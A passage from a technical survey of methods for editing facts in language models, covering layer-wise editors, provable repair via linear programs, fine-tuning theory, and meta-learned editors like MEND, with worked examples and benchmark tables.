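Li and colleagues then tested each layer's share by itself. They replaced one layer's output with its old value plus its share of the residual and measured how much the new answer's probability rose. The rise was close to 1, the maximum, at the last layer, but below 0.1 at the first edited layer on Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. With a target from a separate search, the rise was close to 1 at every layer. The comparison exaggerates the problem because the last layer received all of the residual and the first received only a fifth or a sixth, which should have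 little effect alone even if its direction is perfect.

Their remedy, BLUE, edits only the first and last of the layers usually edited and searches for a separate target at each. An experiment on Llama-3-8B suggests why two layers are enough. When the editor searched for a new target at every layer, the search took 25 steps at layer 4, 11 at layer 5, fewer than one on average at layer 6 and none after that. As in the two-weight example, changing the early layers had already made the edit.

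After 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, BLUE raised MEMIT's efficacy from 65.7% to 99.6% and its specificity from 51.6% to 83.8%. It also raised AlphaEdit's specificity from 67.9% to 75.2%, but on GPT-J AlphaEdit's specificity stayed at about 75%. Li and colleagues copied the scores of the unmodified methods from the AlphaEdit paper, where MEMIT did unusually badly, so the gains over MEMIT are probably overstated.

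### Better targets, or none

Liu and colleagues object that separate searches can return incompatible targets, because many vectors lead to the same answer. They search only at the first edited layer, insert the resulting vector, run the model forward, and use the vectors at the later layers as targets. These targets are compatible because one forward pass produces them all, and the search takes no more computation than MEMIT's.

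Compatible targets still have to be written into the weights. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, repeat the pass over all layers for facts still too far from their targets, until they are close enough or the number of passes reaches a limit. Chen and colleagues found that, even with forward-run targets, each layer still made only about half of its assigned change. In their tests of 2,000 sequential edits, the method of Liu and colleagues matched AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B and did worse on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

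Chen and colleagues therefore drop the intermediate target. MEMIT's and AlphaEdit's formulas both have the form Δ = RB, where R contains the residuals and B depends only on the keys. Their method, DOW-KE, keeps a matrix B of this kind and replaces R with a matrix A that gradient descent finds by running the whole model with all the edited layers in place:

Δ = P_out A B.

The projector P_out removes output directions that are prominent in unrelated text. Gradient descent minimises the same kind of loss that ROME uses to search for a value. Any weakening or change in direction between layers affects the final answer, so gradient descent can correct for it.

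Like ROME's search, DOW-KE has no proof of optimality, but it keeps an exact guarantee at the layer level. Chen and colleagues construct B so that Bk = 0 for every key within a protected set of directions, so the edit has no effect on those keys, whatever A is. The protected set consists of the strongest directions, which together account for a chosen share of the sampled keys' squared length. Real keys usually have components outside this set too, so the exact guarantee covers few of them. Raising the share from 40% to 70% increased specificity from 71.6% to 84.6% but lowered generalization from 97.5% to 94.7%.

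DOW-KE had the best overall score in five of six model and dataset combinations. On Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, its specificity was 78.9%, compared with 67.9% for the published version of AlphaEdit. Most of this gain comes from DOW-KE's rule for choosing protected directions, not from optimizing the layers jointly. When Chen and colleagues used the same rule in AlphaEdit, specificity reached 77.6%, but generalization was only 90.1%. Joint optimization raised generalization to 95.6% at almost the same specificity.

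### Repair as a linear program

In provable repair, the user lists inputs with constraints on the network's final outputs, and an algorithm looks for new weights that satisfy all the constraints. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes two obstacles. First, if several layers change, their weights multiply each other, as w₁ and w₂ do above. Second, changing the weights can turn units on or off, so the constraints split into a separate case for every combination of on and off units. Changing only one layer removes the products, but the second obstacle alone still makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

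*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* removes the switching problem with a method called PRDNN, which runs two copies of the network. One copy never changes and determines which units are on. The other computes the values, and the algorithm can change its weights. With the switches fixed, the output is a linear function of the weights in any one layer. A linear program can therefore find the repair by minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, a kind of problem that has efficient solvers.

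In its running example, a network with one input and three hidden units returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair should move the first output to between −1 and −0.8, and the second to between −0.2 and 0. Let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights of the second and third hidden units, and Δ₄ the change to the third unit's bias, a constant added to its input. The outputs become

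- −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ for the input 0.5;
- −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ for the input 1.5.

The first constraint requires Δ₂ to be at least 0.6. With Δ₂ = 0.6, the second requires 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ to be at least 1.7. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute changes is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0. The outputs are then exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

For a finite list of inputs, PRDNN is guaranteed to find the smallest change to the chosen layer of the two-copy network that satisfies every constraint. If it finds no solution, none exists for that layer. This guarantee holds for almost any activation function, because the algorithm can replace a curved function with its tangent at each input. The guarantee for whole regions of inputs requires activation functions made of linear pieces, but GPT-J and Llama use smooth ones. It also requires listing the linear pieces of the network that the region crosses, which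 is practical mainly for regions of one or two dimensions.

Minimising the change in weights does not minimise the change in behaviour. ROME at least minimises the effect on a sample of preserved keys, while PRDNN's linear program covers only the listed inputs. In the example, the original network returns −1 for the input 1. After the repair, the output is about −1.6 just below that input and −0.47 just above it. The repair creates this jump because the fixed copy switches the third unit on there, where the unit's repaired value is no longer zero.

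APRNN, the method of Tao and colleagues, avoids such jumps by keeping a single ordinary network. It adds constraints that keep each unit in its current state, on or off, for the listed inputs. In their example, a small network returns 0.25 and −0.25 for two inputs, and both outputs should lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Changing one weight from −1 to −0.4 and the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2 changes the outputs to 0.1 and −0.1.

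Any solution of this linear program satisfies the original constraints, but the program may have no solution even when a repair exists, because the repair might require different units to be switched on. APRNN can change the weights of one layer and the biases of all later layers, and it has repaired image classifiers as large as the 152-layer ResNet152. To cover a region, APRNN needs a list of the region's corners. A box around a 4,096-entry vector, the size used in Llama-3-8B, has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ corners.

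### Covering a region without listing its corners

Tao and Thakur's *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* avoids the list of corners. Its method, PREPARED, calculates upper and lower bounds for the output as functions of the new weights. For example, if an input between 1 and 2 is multiplied by a weight w, the product is at most the larger of w and 2w. An upper bound v therefore only has to satisfy two linear inequalities, v ≥ w and v ≥ 2w, whether w is positive or negative.

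The next layer receives bounds that already depend on the new weights. Multiplying them by more unknown weights would make the problem nonlinear again, so in later layers PREPARED keeps the weights fixed and changes only the biases. For a ReLU, it represents the upper bound exactly and replaces the lower bound with a straight line. It then requires the bounds of the final output to lie within the permitted range.

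If the linear program has a solution, every input in the region gets a permitted output. A repair might exist even if the program has no solution, because the bounds are only approximate. PREPARED solved all 423 problems with a single safety property from a network verification competition, each in at most 45 seconds. It solved 62 of the 66 cases in which a network had to satisfy all its properties at once.

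The largest language test used a 12-layer BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. The repaired model had to give the right label for 66 sentences and for all numerical inputs within 0.0001 of them. A verifier had already confirmed this for 60 sentences before the repair, so at most six needed fixing. The repair took 981 seconds and ended with all 66 confirmed. When the permitted distance was 0.0005, the verifier could handle only 26 sentences, which shows how quickly bounds weaken in a deep transformer.

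### Constraints on gradients in Llama and Qwen

ProGrad, from Tao and Thakur's *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025), is the only one of these methods tested on recent chat models. It enforces linear constraints on the gradient of the output with respect to the input, not on the answer itself. Such gradients measure how strongly each input token influences the output, and researchers use them to explain a model's decisions.

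The test used sentences whose sentiment Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B had misclassified but a larger model of the same family had classified correctly. ProGrad had to make the small model's influence scores match the large one's to within 0.05 for 100 sentences or within 0.1 for 200. It satisfied every constraint, while ordinary fine-tuning satisfied at most 67%.

This result doesn't solve the problem of nonlinear layers after an edit. ProGrad changed only the last matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each token, so no later layer could distort the change. The general method can handle several ReLU layers at the end of a network, but Tao and Thakur did not use that capability in the language model tests. Although the influence scores matched, Llama-3.2-1B classified only about 60% of other sentences correctly, as before.

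The table shows what the repairs with PREPARED and ProGrad cost. Accuracy is on separate test data, in percent.

| Method | Model | Inputs covered | Time | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | CIFAR10 image classifier, 17 million weights | 50 images and their surroundings | 88 seconds | 79.2 | 75.3 |
| PREPARED | TinyImageNet classifier, 52 million weights | 50 images and their surroundings | 11 minutes | 28.9 | 28.2 |
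| PREPARED | 12-layer BERT | 66 sentences, within 0.0001 | 16 minutes | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| PREPARED | 12-layer BERT | 26 sentences, within 0.0005 | 5 minutes | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| ProGrad | Llama-3.2-1B | 200 sentences | 10 minutes | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| ProGrad | Qwen3-1.7B | 200 sentences | 32 minutes | 85.9 | 88.1 |

The repair times are practical, but the loss of four points on CIFAR10 after a repair for only 50 images is concerning, because a proof about the listed inputs doesn't limit the damage to other inputs.

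### Writing a fact as a constraint

For one prompt, the new answer "London" ranks first if its score exceeds every other token's score, and each of these comparisons is a linear inequality. A longer answer needs one set of inequalities per token, with the correct earlier tokens already in the prompt. If all of them hold, a model that always picks the top token will generate exactly this answer. Another set could require the end-of-text marker to come next, which would prevent the rambling after the answer that is a problem in many edits. A model-level guarantee for a listed prompt is therefore possible in principle.

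A whole-network proof takes a lot of computation if the constraints apply to a layer in the middle of a large model. PRDNN's linear program has one row per inequality and one column per weight. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 59 million weights in a single edited matrix. Making one answer token beat every other token at one prompt would therefore need about 7.5 trillion coefficients. A solver could exploit the coefficients' regular structure or leave out tokens that are never likely, but none of these papers tries this with facts.

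The harder problem is to describe all the prompts that express the fact. These proofs cover regions of nearby numerical inputs, and prompts with the same meaning don't form such a region. "The capital of France is" and "Which city is France's capital?" have different words in a different order. Most points within 0.0001 of either prompt's vectors don't correspond to any text, and a region large enough to contain both prompts would also include prompts that need other answers. So the user must list prompts one by one, and no such list can be complete.

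Tao and Thakur acknowledge this limitation for PREPARED. They say that a user must state the property formally, and that this may be difficult or impossible for chatbots. They mention work on simpler substitute properties and on learning properties from data, but a proof would then cover only the substitute.

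## Fine-tuning on new facts

When fine-tuning changes only a single linear layer, gradient descent provably finds the smallest weight change that stores the fact, but this change does not account for the preserved keys. For a whole transformer, no theorem bounds how much fine-tuning damages other knowledge. A version of fine-tuning published at ICLR 2026 stored more facts than any closed-form editor it was compared with.

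### What a training step does

To make a model name London as the capital of France, fine-tuning runs the model on the prompt and computes a loss, usually −log p, where p is the probability of "London". For a longer answer, the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens. Back-propagation then computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight by applying the chain rule from the last layer to the first. The optimiser moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats until the answer is likely enough.

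For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W has rank one, like ROME's change. The matrix maps the key k to the output o = Wk. Let the error signal g be the gradient of the loss with respect to o. Because oᵢ is the sum of Wᵢⱼkⱼ over j, the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is gᵢkⱼ. The gradient with respect to W is therefore the outer product gkᵀ, which has rank one because all its rows are multiples of k.

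The gradient for a prompt is a sum of outer products, one for each token. ROME writes only at the last token of the subject's name, but fine-tuning can also write at tokens such as "capital" and "is", whose keys may resemble those in prompts about other countries.

### One fact in one linear layer

Suppose the loss is half the squared error, ½|r − Δk|², and training starts from Δ = 0.

1. The gradient is −(r − Δk)kᵀ, so a step of size η changes Δ to Δ + η(r − Δk)kᵀ.
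2. The remaining error e = r − Δk therefore becomes (1 − ηkᵀk)e. If η is between 0 and 2/(kᵀk), the error shrinks towards zero.
3. Every step adds some vector times kᵀ, so the limit has the form akᵀ. It must satisfy akᵀk = r, which gives Δ = rkᵀ/(kᵀk).
4. Any other exact fit is Δ + N with Nk = 0. Multiplying Δ and N entry by entry and adding up gives rᵀNk/(kᵀk) = 0, so ‖Δ + N‖² = ‖Δ‖² + ‖N‖². No exact fit is smaller than Δ.

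In the 2×2 example, where the key (1,1) should return (1,3), kᵀk = 2, so the step size η must be below 1. With η = 0.25, the error halves at every step, and the second row of Δ goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.75) and approaches (1,1). This limit is the edit that ignores the preserved keys. Its damage is 5, compared with 3.2 for ROME, because gradient descent minimises the size of the weight change, while ROME minimises the change's effect on the preserved keys.

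The proof needs plain gradient descent, but language models are often trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, approximate Adam's early steps by using only the sign of each gradient entry. For the key (2, 1) and the residual (0, 3), gradient descent changes the second row of the weight matrix by (1.2, 0.6). Sign-based steps change it by (1, 1), which also fits but is a larger change.

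### Models that stay nearly linear

Kernel theory studies what happens if a network stays close to its linear approximation throughout training. Let f(x) be the model's score for some answer to the prompt x. A training step on another prompt x′ then changes f(x) in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩,

the neural tangent kernel. If training changes one matrix and only one token matters in each prompt, the outer products give K = (gᵀg′)(kᵀk′), where g and g′ are now the gradients of the two scores at the matrix's output. A step on one prompt affects the other only if both the keys and these gradients overlap.

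If the kernel stays fixed during training and its matrix of values for the training prompts is invertible, the linear proof carries over. With squared loss and small steps, gradient descent fits every training answer using the smallest weight change. Malladi and colleagues prove that the fine-tuning of a language model approaches this regime under three conditions:

- The model's width, which for a transformer is the length of its token vectors, goes to infinity.
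- Its output stays bounded as the width grows, training can still change it, and its computations belong to a broad class that includes transformers.
- The task is "natural", meaning that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve it perfectly when given a suitable prompt.

The last condition excludes most edits because it requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output to vanish before training starts. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this derivative is p − 1 for the score of the target token, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. It is therefore near zero if the model already gives the target answer and near −1 if the model assigns that answer a very low probability. CounterFact consists of statements to which models assign low probability, so the condition fails for the kind of fact that editing methods are meant to write.

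Malladi and colleagues didn't edit facts in their experiments either. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks, and fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behaviour on 8 of them. The criterion was lenient, since the linear approximation had to reproduce only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty that pulls the weights back to their original values, and they don't assume a natural task. They prove that the weights then move at most 2LE/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty, E is the model's initial error on the training data and L limits how fast the output changes with the weights. For an edit, E is large, so keeping the model nearly linear requires a strong penalty, which also makes the new fact harder to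 learn. The proof assumes squared loss, gradient descent and outputs that change smoothly near the original weights. Its bound on the gap between the model and its linear approximation also keeps growing with training time.

In their tests on RoBERTa-base, the penalty reduced this gap less reliably than the theory suggests. On a sentiment task, the gap was 2.79 without a penalty, 3.40 with λ = 0.1 and 1.71 with λ = 50. The strongest penalty also lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%.

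For larger models, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes during fine-tuning, mostly in size and much less in direction. It proves that, under this condition, training follows the path it would take with a fixed kernel, but at a different speed and with a limited perturbation. That would make the effects of fine-tuning easier to predict, but a predictable edit can still damage other facts. None of these theorems guarantees that fine-tuning can add a single new fact to a deployed model, or that it will leave other answers unchanged.

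### Adding the results of separate training runs

A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding two task vectors to the original model often gives a model that can do both tasks, and subtracting one can make the model forget that task. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove when these operations work in a nonlinear transformer, without assuming that the model stays nearly linear.

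Each task in the theorem has a characteristic pattern, a vector of length one. Let α be the dot product of two tasks' patterns, which is positive if the tasks support each other, zero if they are unrelated and negative if they conflict. The merged model adds the first task vector in full and the second multiplied by λ. It performs both tasks well if α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − α + β, where β is a small constant, although a very large λ harms the first task. If the tasks conflict, no λ works for both. If they are unrelated, the model fails the second task but keeps the first for any λ ≤ 0 that isn't too large in size.

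The theorem relies on strong simplifications:

- The transformer has one layer and one attention head, and training starts from random weights and leaves the output weights fixed.
- Every task is a choice between two labels, trained with hinge loss, which is zero once an answer is correct by a sufficient margin.
- Each token is the task's pattern, its negative or one of a set of irrelevant vectors orthogonal to the pattern and to each other. The label depends on whether the pattern or its negative is more frequent.
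- The network is wide enough, and the training batches are large enough.

The theorem assumes a large set of examples in which a majority of tokens determines the label. A single fact has no such set, so the theorem doesn't cover edits to a deployed model. In the language experiment, Li and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on three whole novels and then subtracted the task vector for the first Harry Potter book. The overlap between the model's output and the original text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The similar drops for the two Harry Potter books agree with the theorem's prediction that related tasks are hard to separate, but the drop for *Pride and Prejudice* shows that removing one book can also affect a very different one.

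### One fact at a time or all facts together

Most editing studies used fine-tuning as a weak baseline. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* found a reason for the weakness in their code, which trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved to the next and never returned. The paper calls this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, going through the whole set of facts several times.

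The linear case shows why the order matters. The edit above changed the second row of Δ to (1,1). Suppose a second fact requires the key (1,0) to return (1,−1). Training on this fact alone changes the row to (−1,1). The key (1,1) then returns (1,1) again, so the second edit has undone the first. Training on the first fact again and then on the second changes the row to (−1,2), which gives the first fact half of its wanted change. A third pass over both facts raises this to three quarters. With more passes, the row converges to (−1,3), which fits both facts.

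The paper tested the same change of order on real models, with one fact per step in both orders. The table shows results on 1,000 zsRE facts for FT-M, which trains one layer on the whole answer. Capability is an average score on general language tasks, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Efficacy, depth-first | Efficacy, breadth-first | Capability before editing | Capability, depth-first | Capability, breadth-first |
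|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 | 99.7 | 57.3 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 | 100.0 | 44.8 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 99.8 | 58.5 | 25.4 | 34.3 |

Results for Llama-3-8B confirm that later facts overwrote earlier ones. After depth-first training on five groups of 200 facts, the success rate was 51% for the first group and 96% for the last. After breadth-first training, the success rate was between 97% and 99% for every group.

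Repeated passes did not prevent the loss of general abilities. Computing each step from a mini-batch of several facts preserved these abilities much better, because a gradient from a single fact is erratic. Larger batches slightly reduced generalization.

Breadth-first training does not make every kind of fine-tuning work. FT-L, a baseline in many older comparisons, still scored near zero because it trains on only the last token of the answer. RoseLoRA also scored near zero because it changes too few weights.

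### Which layer to train

The paper then searched for the best place to edit. In Llama-3-8B, it tried training five parts of each of the 32 layers: the whole layer, the attention, the feed-forward network, and each of two matrices in that network. Nearly all of the 160 options stored the facts almost perfectly, which is further evidence that an edit needn't change the place where the model recalls the old answer.

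Generalization was best when training changed early layers, around 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. The models kept their general abilities best when training changed a single matrix, usually in a later layer. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains only the matrix W in layer 22 of Llama-3-8B and in layer 6 of Qwen2.5-7B, but all of layer 23 in Mistral-7B. The search measured general abilities on three of the five tasks that the paper later used to score the method, so those scores may be slightly favourable.

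### Results up to 100,000 edits

The main comparison used 3,000 facts and free generation. For all methods, the paper added an end-of-text marker to the new answers so that the models learned to stop after the answer. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B in percent. RLEdit is a meta-learned editor.

| Method | zsRE efficacy | zsRE generalization | Capability after zsRE | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | Capability after CounterFact |
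|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 55.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |

LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, beating the next best method by an average of 34 points. It took less than a second per edit, while AlphaEdit took about ten. It was weakest at generalization on CounterFact, where this version of the test puts irrelevant text before the prompt. Adding random openings before the prompt during training, as MEMIT and AlphaEdit do, raised LocFT-BF's generalization from 33.2% to 50.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 11.8% to 44.9% on Qwen2.5-7B.

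On zsRE, the method had nearly perfect efficacy after 100,000 edits to the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, although generalization declined. The meta-learned competitors' general abilities fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits. On Qwen2.5-72B, 100,000 edits gave 99.8% efficacy and 57.6% generalization, and capability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

Results also depend on the code. CounterFact generalization on Llama-3-8B rose from 33.2% to 71.5% when LocFT-BF was run in a different software library, LlamaFactory. The paper suggests that the difference comes from implementation details, such as averaging the loss over tokens instead of over facts. Smaller gaps between editing methods may therefore be due more to their code than to the methods themselves.

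The same library made it possible to train all the weights, which the paper rejects as too destructive. This is true of Llama-3-8B, where capability fell to 31.5% after CounterFact edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, it fell only from 58.5% to 53.5%, and zsRE edits did no measurable harm.

### What this means for earlier comparisons

Many papers justified a specialised editor by showing that it beat fine-tuning. If they fine-tuned on one fact at a time, they showed only that the editor beat a poor way of fine-tuning. The ICLR presentation of *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* gives the AlphaEdit and RLEdit papers as examples. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, had already made fine-tuning competitive by applying the loss only to the answer and adding paraphrases and unedited facts to the training data.

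But LocFT-BF has an advantage over a truly sequential editor, because it trains on all the facts together and can repair any it overwrites. Closed-form editors can also solve for all facts jointly, and the batch-equivalent update reaches that joint solution one edit at a time, but the paper didn't include it in its comparison. A live system using LocFT-BF would have to keep every past edit and retrain on the full set when new facts arrive. At the reported 0.27 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, one run on 100,000 facts would take about seven and a half hours. The paper suggests collecting new facts and training on them in batches.

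### Better results without a preservation theorem

LocFT-BF trains the model directly on the new answer. Each gradient passes through all the layers after the edited one, so the next step can correct errors caused by their nonlinear functions. Most closed-form editors instead fit the edit to a fixed target vector, which can fail to produce the new answer. AlphaEdit's theorem does not guarantee that the edit itself works.

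Another possible reason is that the null-space condition rules out harmless changes. In *CrispEdit*, which applies a projection to fine-tuning, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a single layer, every weight change that leaves the preserved keys' values unchanged is also in a direction of zero curvature for the loss on the same texts. Curvature measures how quickly a loss rises as the weights move. The reverse need not hold, so an editor that restricts only curvature can allow more changes. This probably doesn't explain the results on Llama-3-8B, where AlphaEdit's default projector rules out very little.

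The choice of tests also favoured fine-tuning. The LocFT-BF paper replaced tests of locality with tests of general capability, arguing that these check for damage more directly and rigorously. Exams and translation tasks detect a broken model, but a model can pass them and still give wrong answers about subjects related to the edited one.

### Unrelated answers that changed

In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) reran LocFT-BF and measured locality. The table shows the results with teacher forcing, in percent, after 3,000 CounterFact edits.

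| Method | Llama-3-8B efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Capability | Qwen2.5-7B efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 | 62.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 54.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 17.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 | 99.6 | 55.2 | 8.1 | 50.1 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 | 99.6 | 68.1 | 29.5 | 50.5 |

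On Llama-3-8B, LocFT-BF changed about 98% of the predictions it should have left alone. The model's capability on five tasks also fell by 20 points, although the original LocFT-BF paper had found almost no loss on the same tasks. On zsRE, locality (the share of predictions correctly left unchanged) was 51%, and capability didn't fall. AlphaEdit also did badly, but its locality on Llama-3-8B was much better than LocFT-BF's.

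The kernel formula suggests why CounterFact is so much harder. Its neighbouring prompts often have the same kind of question and the same original answer as the edit, so their keys and gradients probably both overlap with the edit's.

Jeong and colleagues blame the loss function. It falls whenever the new answer gains probability, whether the model raises that answer's score or lowers the scores of all the others, and it does nothing to preserve the ranking of those other answers. It also keeps falling as the new answer's probability rises, long after that answer has become the top choice.

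Their method, KLOD, stops raising the probability of the new answer's tokens once it reaches 85%. It adds one penalty for changing the relative probabilities of all other tokens at those positions, and another for changing the model's predictions within the prompt. Both penalties use only the edit prompts, and KLOD has no preservation theorem either. On Llama-3-8B, locality stayed at 2.0% with early stopping alone and reached 44.8% with both penalties, so more than half of the unrelated predictions still changed.

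KLOD kept its advantage after 150,000 zsRE edits, with locality of around 60%, compared with around 30% for LocFT-BF. The main tests in both papers leave out portability, so they don't show whether a model can draw conclusions from the facts it has learned this way.

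## Meta-learned editors

Training on thousands of example edits lets a meta-learned editor produce a weight change for a new fact in about a second or less. This training lowers the editor's average error over the examples but doesn't bound its error on any one edit. Later editors went back to solving linear equations for part of the computation, and one of the most successful, UltraEdit, has no trained editor network.

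### Two loops

Training alternates between an inner loop, which makes an edit, and an outer loop, which improves the editor. For one example, the steps are:

1. Run the language model on "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and compute the fine-tuning gradient for the new answer, "Boris Johnson".
2. Let the editor turn this gradient into a weight change, and apply it. This completes the inner loop.
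3. Give the edited model a paraphrase, such as "Who is the UK PM?", and compute the loss −log p for "Boris Johnson".
4. Give it an unrelated question, such as "What team does Messi play for?", and compute the KL divergence, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved from the original model's.
5. Add the two losses, back-propagate the sum through the edited model into the editor, and adjust the editor's weights.
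6. Undo the edit and take the next example.

After training, an edit is fast because it needs only the first two steps, but neither step checks whether the edit carries over to paraphrases or leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

An early editor of this kind was KnowledgeEditor, from *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021). It starts from the aim of minimising the loss on the new answer while keeping every other prediction the same. Optimising under such a nonlinear constraint is generally intractable, so the method replaces the constraint with a penalty in the training loss. For models that generate text, the penalty must also be approximated, because there are unlimited possible outputs. The editor therefore learns to keep changes to other answers small on average, which is a much weaker requirement than leaving every other prediction unchanged.

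KnowledgeEditor also failed on larger models. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) measured edit success, which is accuracy on edit prompts and paraphrases together. KnowledgeEditor reached 95% and 98% on two models with 110 million and 139 million weights, but at most 4% on four models with 2.7 billion to 11 billion weights.

### MEND and the two vectors in a gradient

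An editor that takes the full gradient as input is difficult to build because it would be so large. A 10,000 × 10,000 weight matrix has a gradient with 100 million entries. Even a linear map from this gradient to a rank-one weight change would need 2 trillion weights, far more than the language model itself.

MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, avoids this because the gradient for one token is an outer product gkᵀ. The key k and the error signal g contain everything in the gradient, and together they have only 20,000 entries. A full linear map from these entries to 20,000 new ones would have 400 million weights. MEND reduces this number further by writing the map as a product of two thin matrices, which have 4 million weights in total if their shared dimension is 100.

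The editor normalises k and g, joins them into one vector, passes this through two small layers and splits the result into two new vectors, k̃ and g̃. The weight change is

Δ = −α g̃k̃ᵀ,

summed over the tokens, where α is a step size that the editor also learns. Each small layer adds a correction to its input, and the corrections start at zero, so training starts from something close to an ordinary fine-tuning step.

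For any key q, the change adds −αg̃(k̃ᵀq) to the value, so k̃ determines which keys the edit affects and g̃ determines what it adds to their values. In the 2×2 example, plain gradient descent uses the key (1,1) as k̃ and causes damage of 5. An editor that returned k̃ = (0.2, 0.8) with the right step size would make the same edit as ROME, with damage of 3.2. ROME calculates this vector from the preserved keys, whereas MEND has to learn a suitable one from examples, and no theorem guarantees that it does.

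MEND worked at model sizes where KnowledgeEditor failed. On GPT-J, where the edits were ten-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, MEND had an edit success of 88%, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. It raised perplexity on other text by 0.03, while fine-tuning raised it by 0.13. On an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model, MEND's advantage in edit success was smaller, at 89% compared with 87%. Training the editor took less than a day on one GPU.

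### What a low average promises

The outer loss is an average over training edits. Because −log p is never negative, a low average limits how many edits can fail badly. By Markov's inequality, if −log p averages 0.1 over some population of edits, at most about 14% of them can leave the new answer with a probability below one half. But the inequality doesn't identify these edits or limit how low the probability can fall. ROME's equation holds for every edit, although it covers only one matrix's output for one key.

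Despite its training, MEND can also change a model's answers to questions closely related to the edited fact. After Mitchell and colleagues used it to edit a small model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, the model also named him as vice president. The outer loop penalises changes in the model's answers to randomly chosen questions, which are rarely so close to the edited fact.

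A generalization bound limits how much worse a trained system does on new examples than on its training examples. Mitchell and colleagues state no such bound in their main argument for MEND, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) state none for their editor, RLEdit, in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*. Both papers rely on test results instead.

Ordinary statistics can give a more modest guarantee for a trained editor. Suppose the editor is tested on 1,000 independently drawn edits, each made to the original model. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true success rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about four percentage points below its success rate on the test. This guarantee covers only the average success rate, and only when future edits come from the same distribution and start from the same model. It therefore doesn't cover new kinds of facts or sequential editing.

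Li and colleagues tested the second case by making 8,000 successive zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 20, after which MEND's efficacy was 0%. They attribute this to the mismatch between an editor trained on the original model and a model that keeps changing. That can't be the whole explanation, because retraining the editor during the sequence still gave 0% on zsRE and raised efficacy only from 0% to 10% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The accumulated changes had probably ruined the model itself.

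### Many proposals, one equation

MEND handles a batch of edits by adding up the changes it computes for each one. If the same edit appears twice, the total change is twice as large as for a single edit. In tests on a small question-answering model, edit success fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 edits at once, even with an editor trained for batches of that size.

MALMEN, a 2024 successor, combines the proposals by least squares, as Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EMSEdit*, set out. For each edit, it first calculates how much the proposed change would move the value of that edit's own key, which is d = −αg̃(k̃ᵀk). It puts these vectors into a matrix D and the keys into K₁, then minimises

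‖ΔK₁ − D‖² + λ‖Δ‖².

The solution is

Δ = DK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

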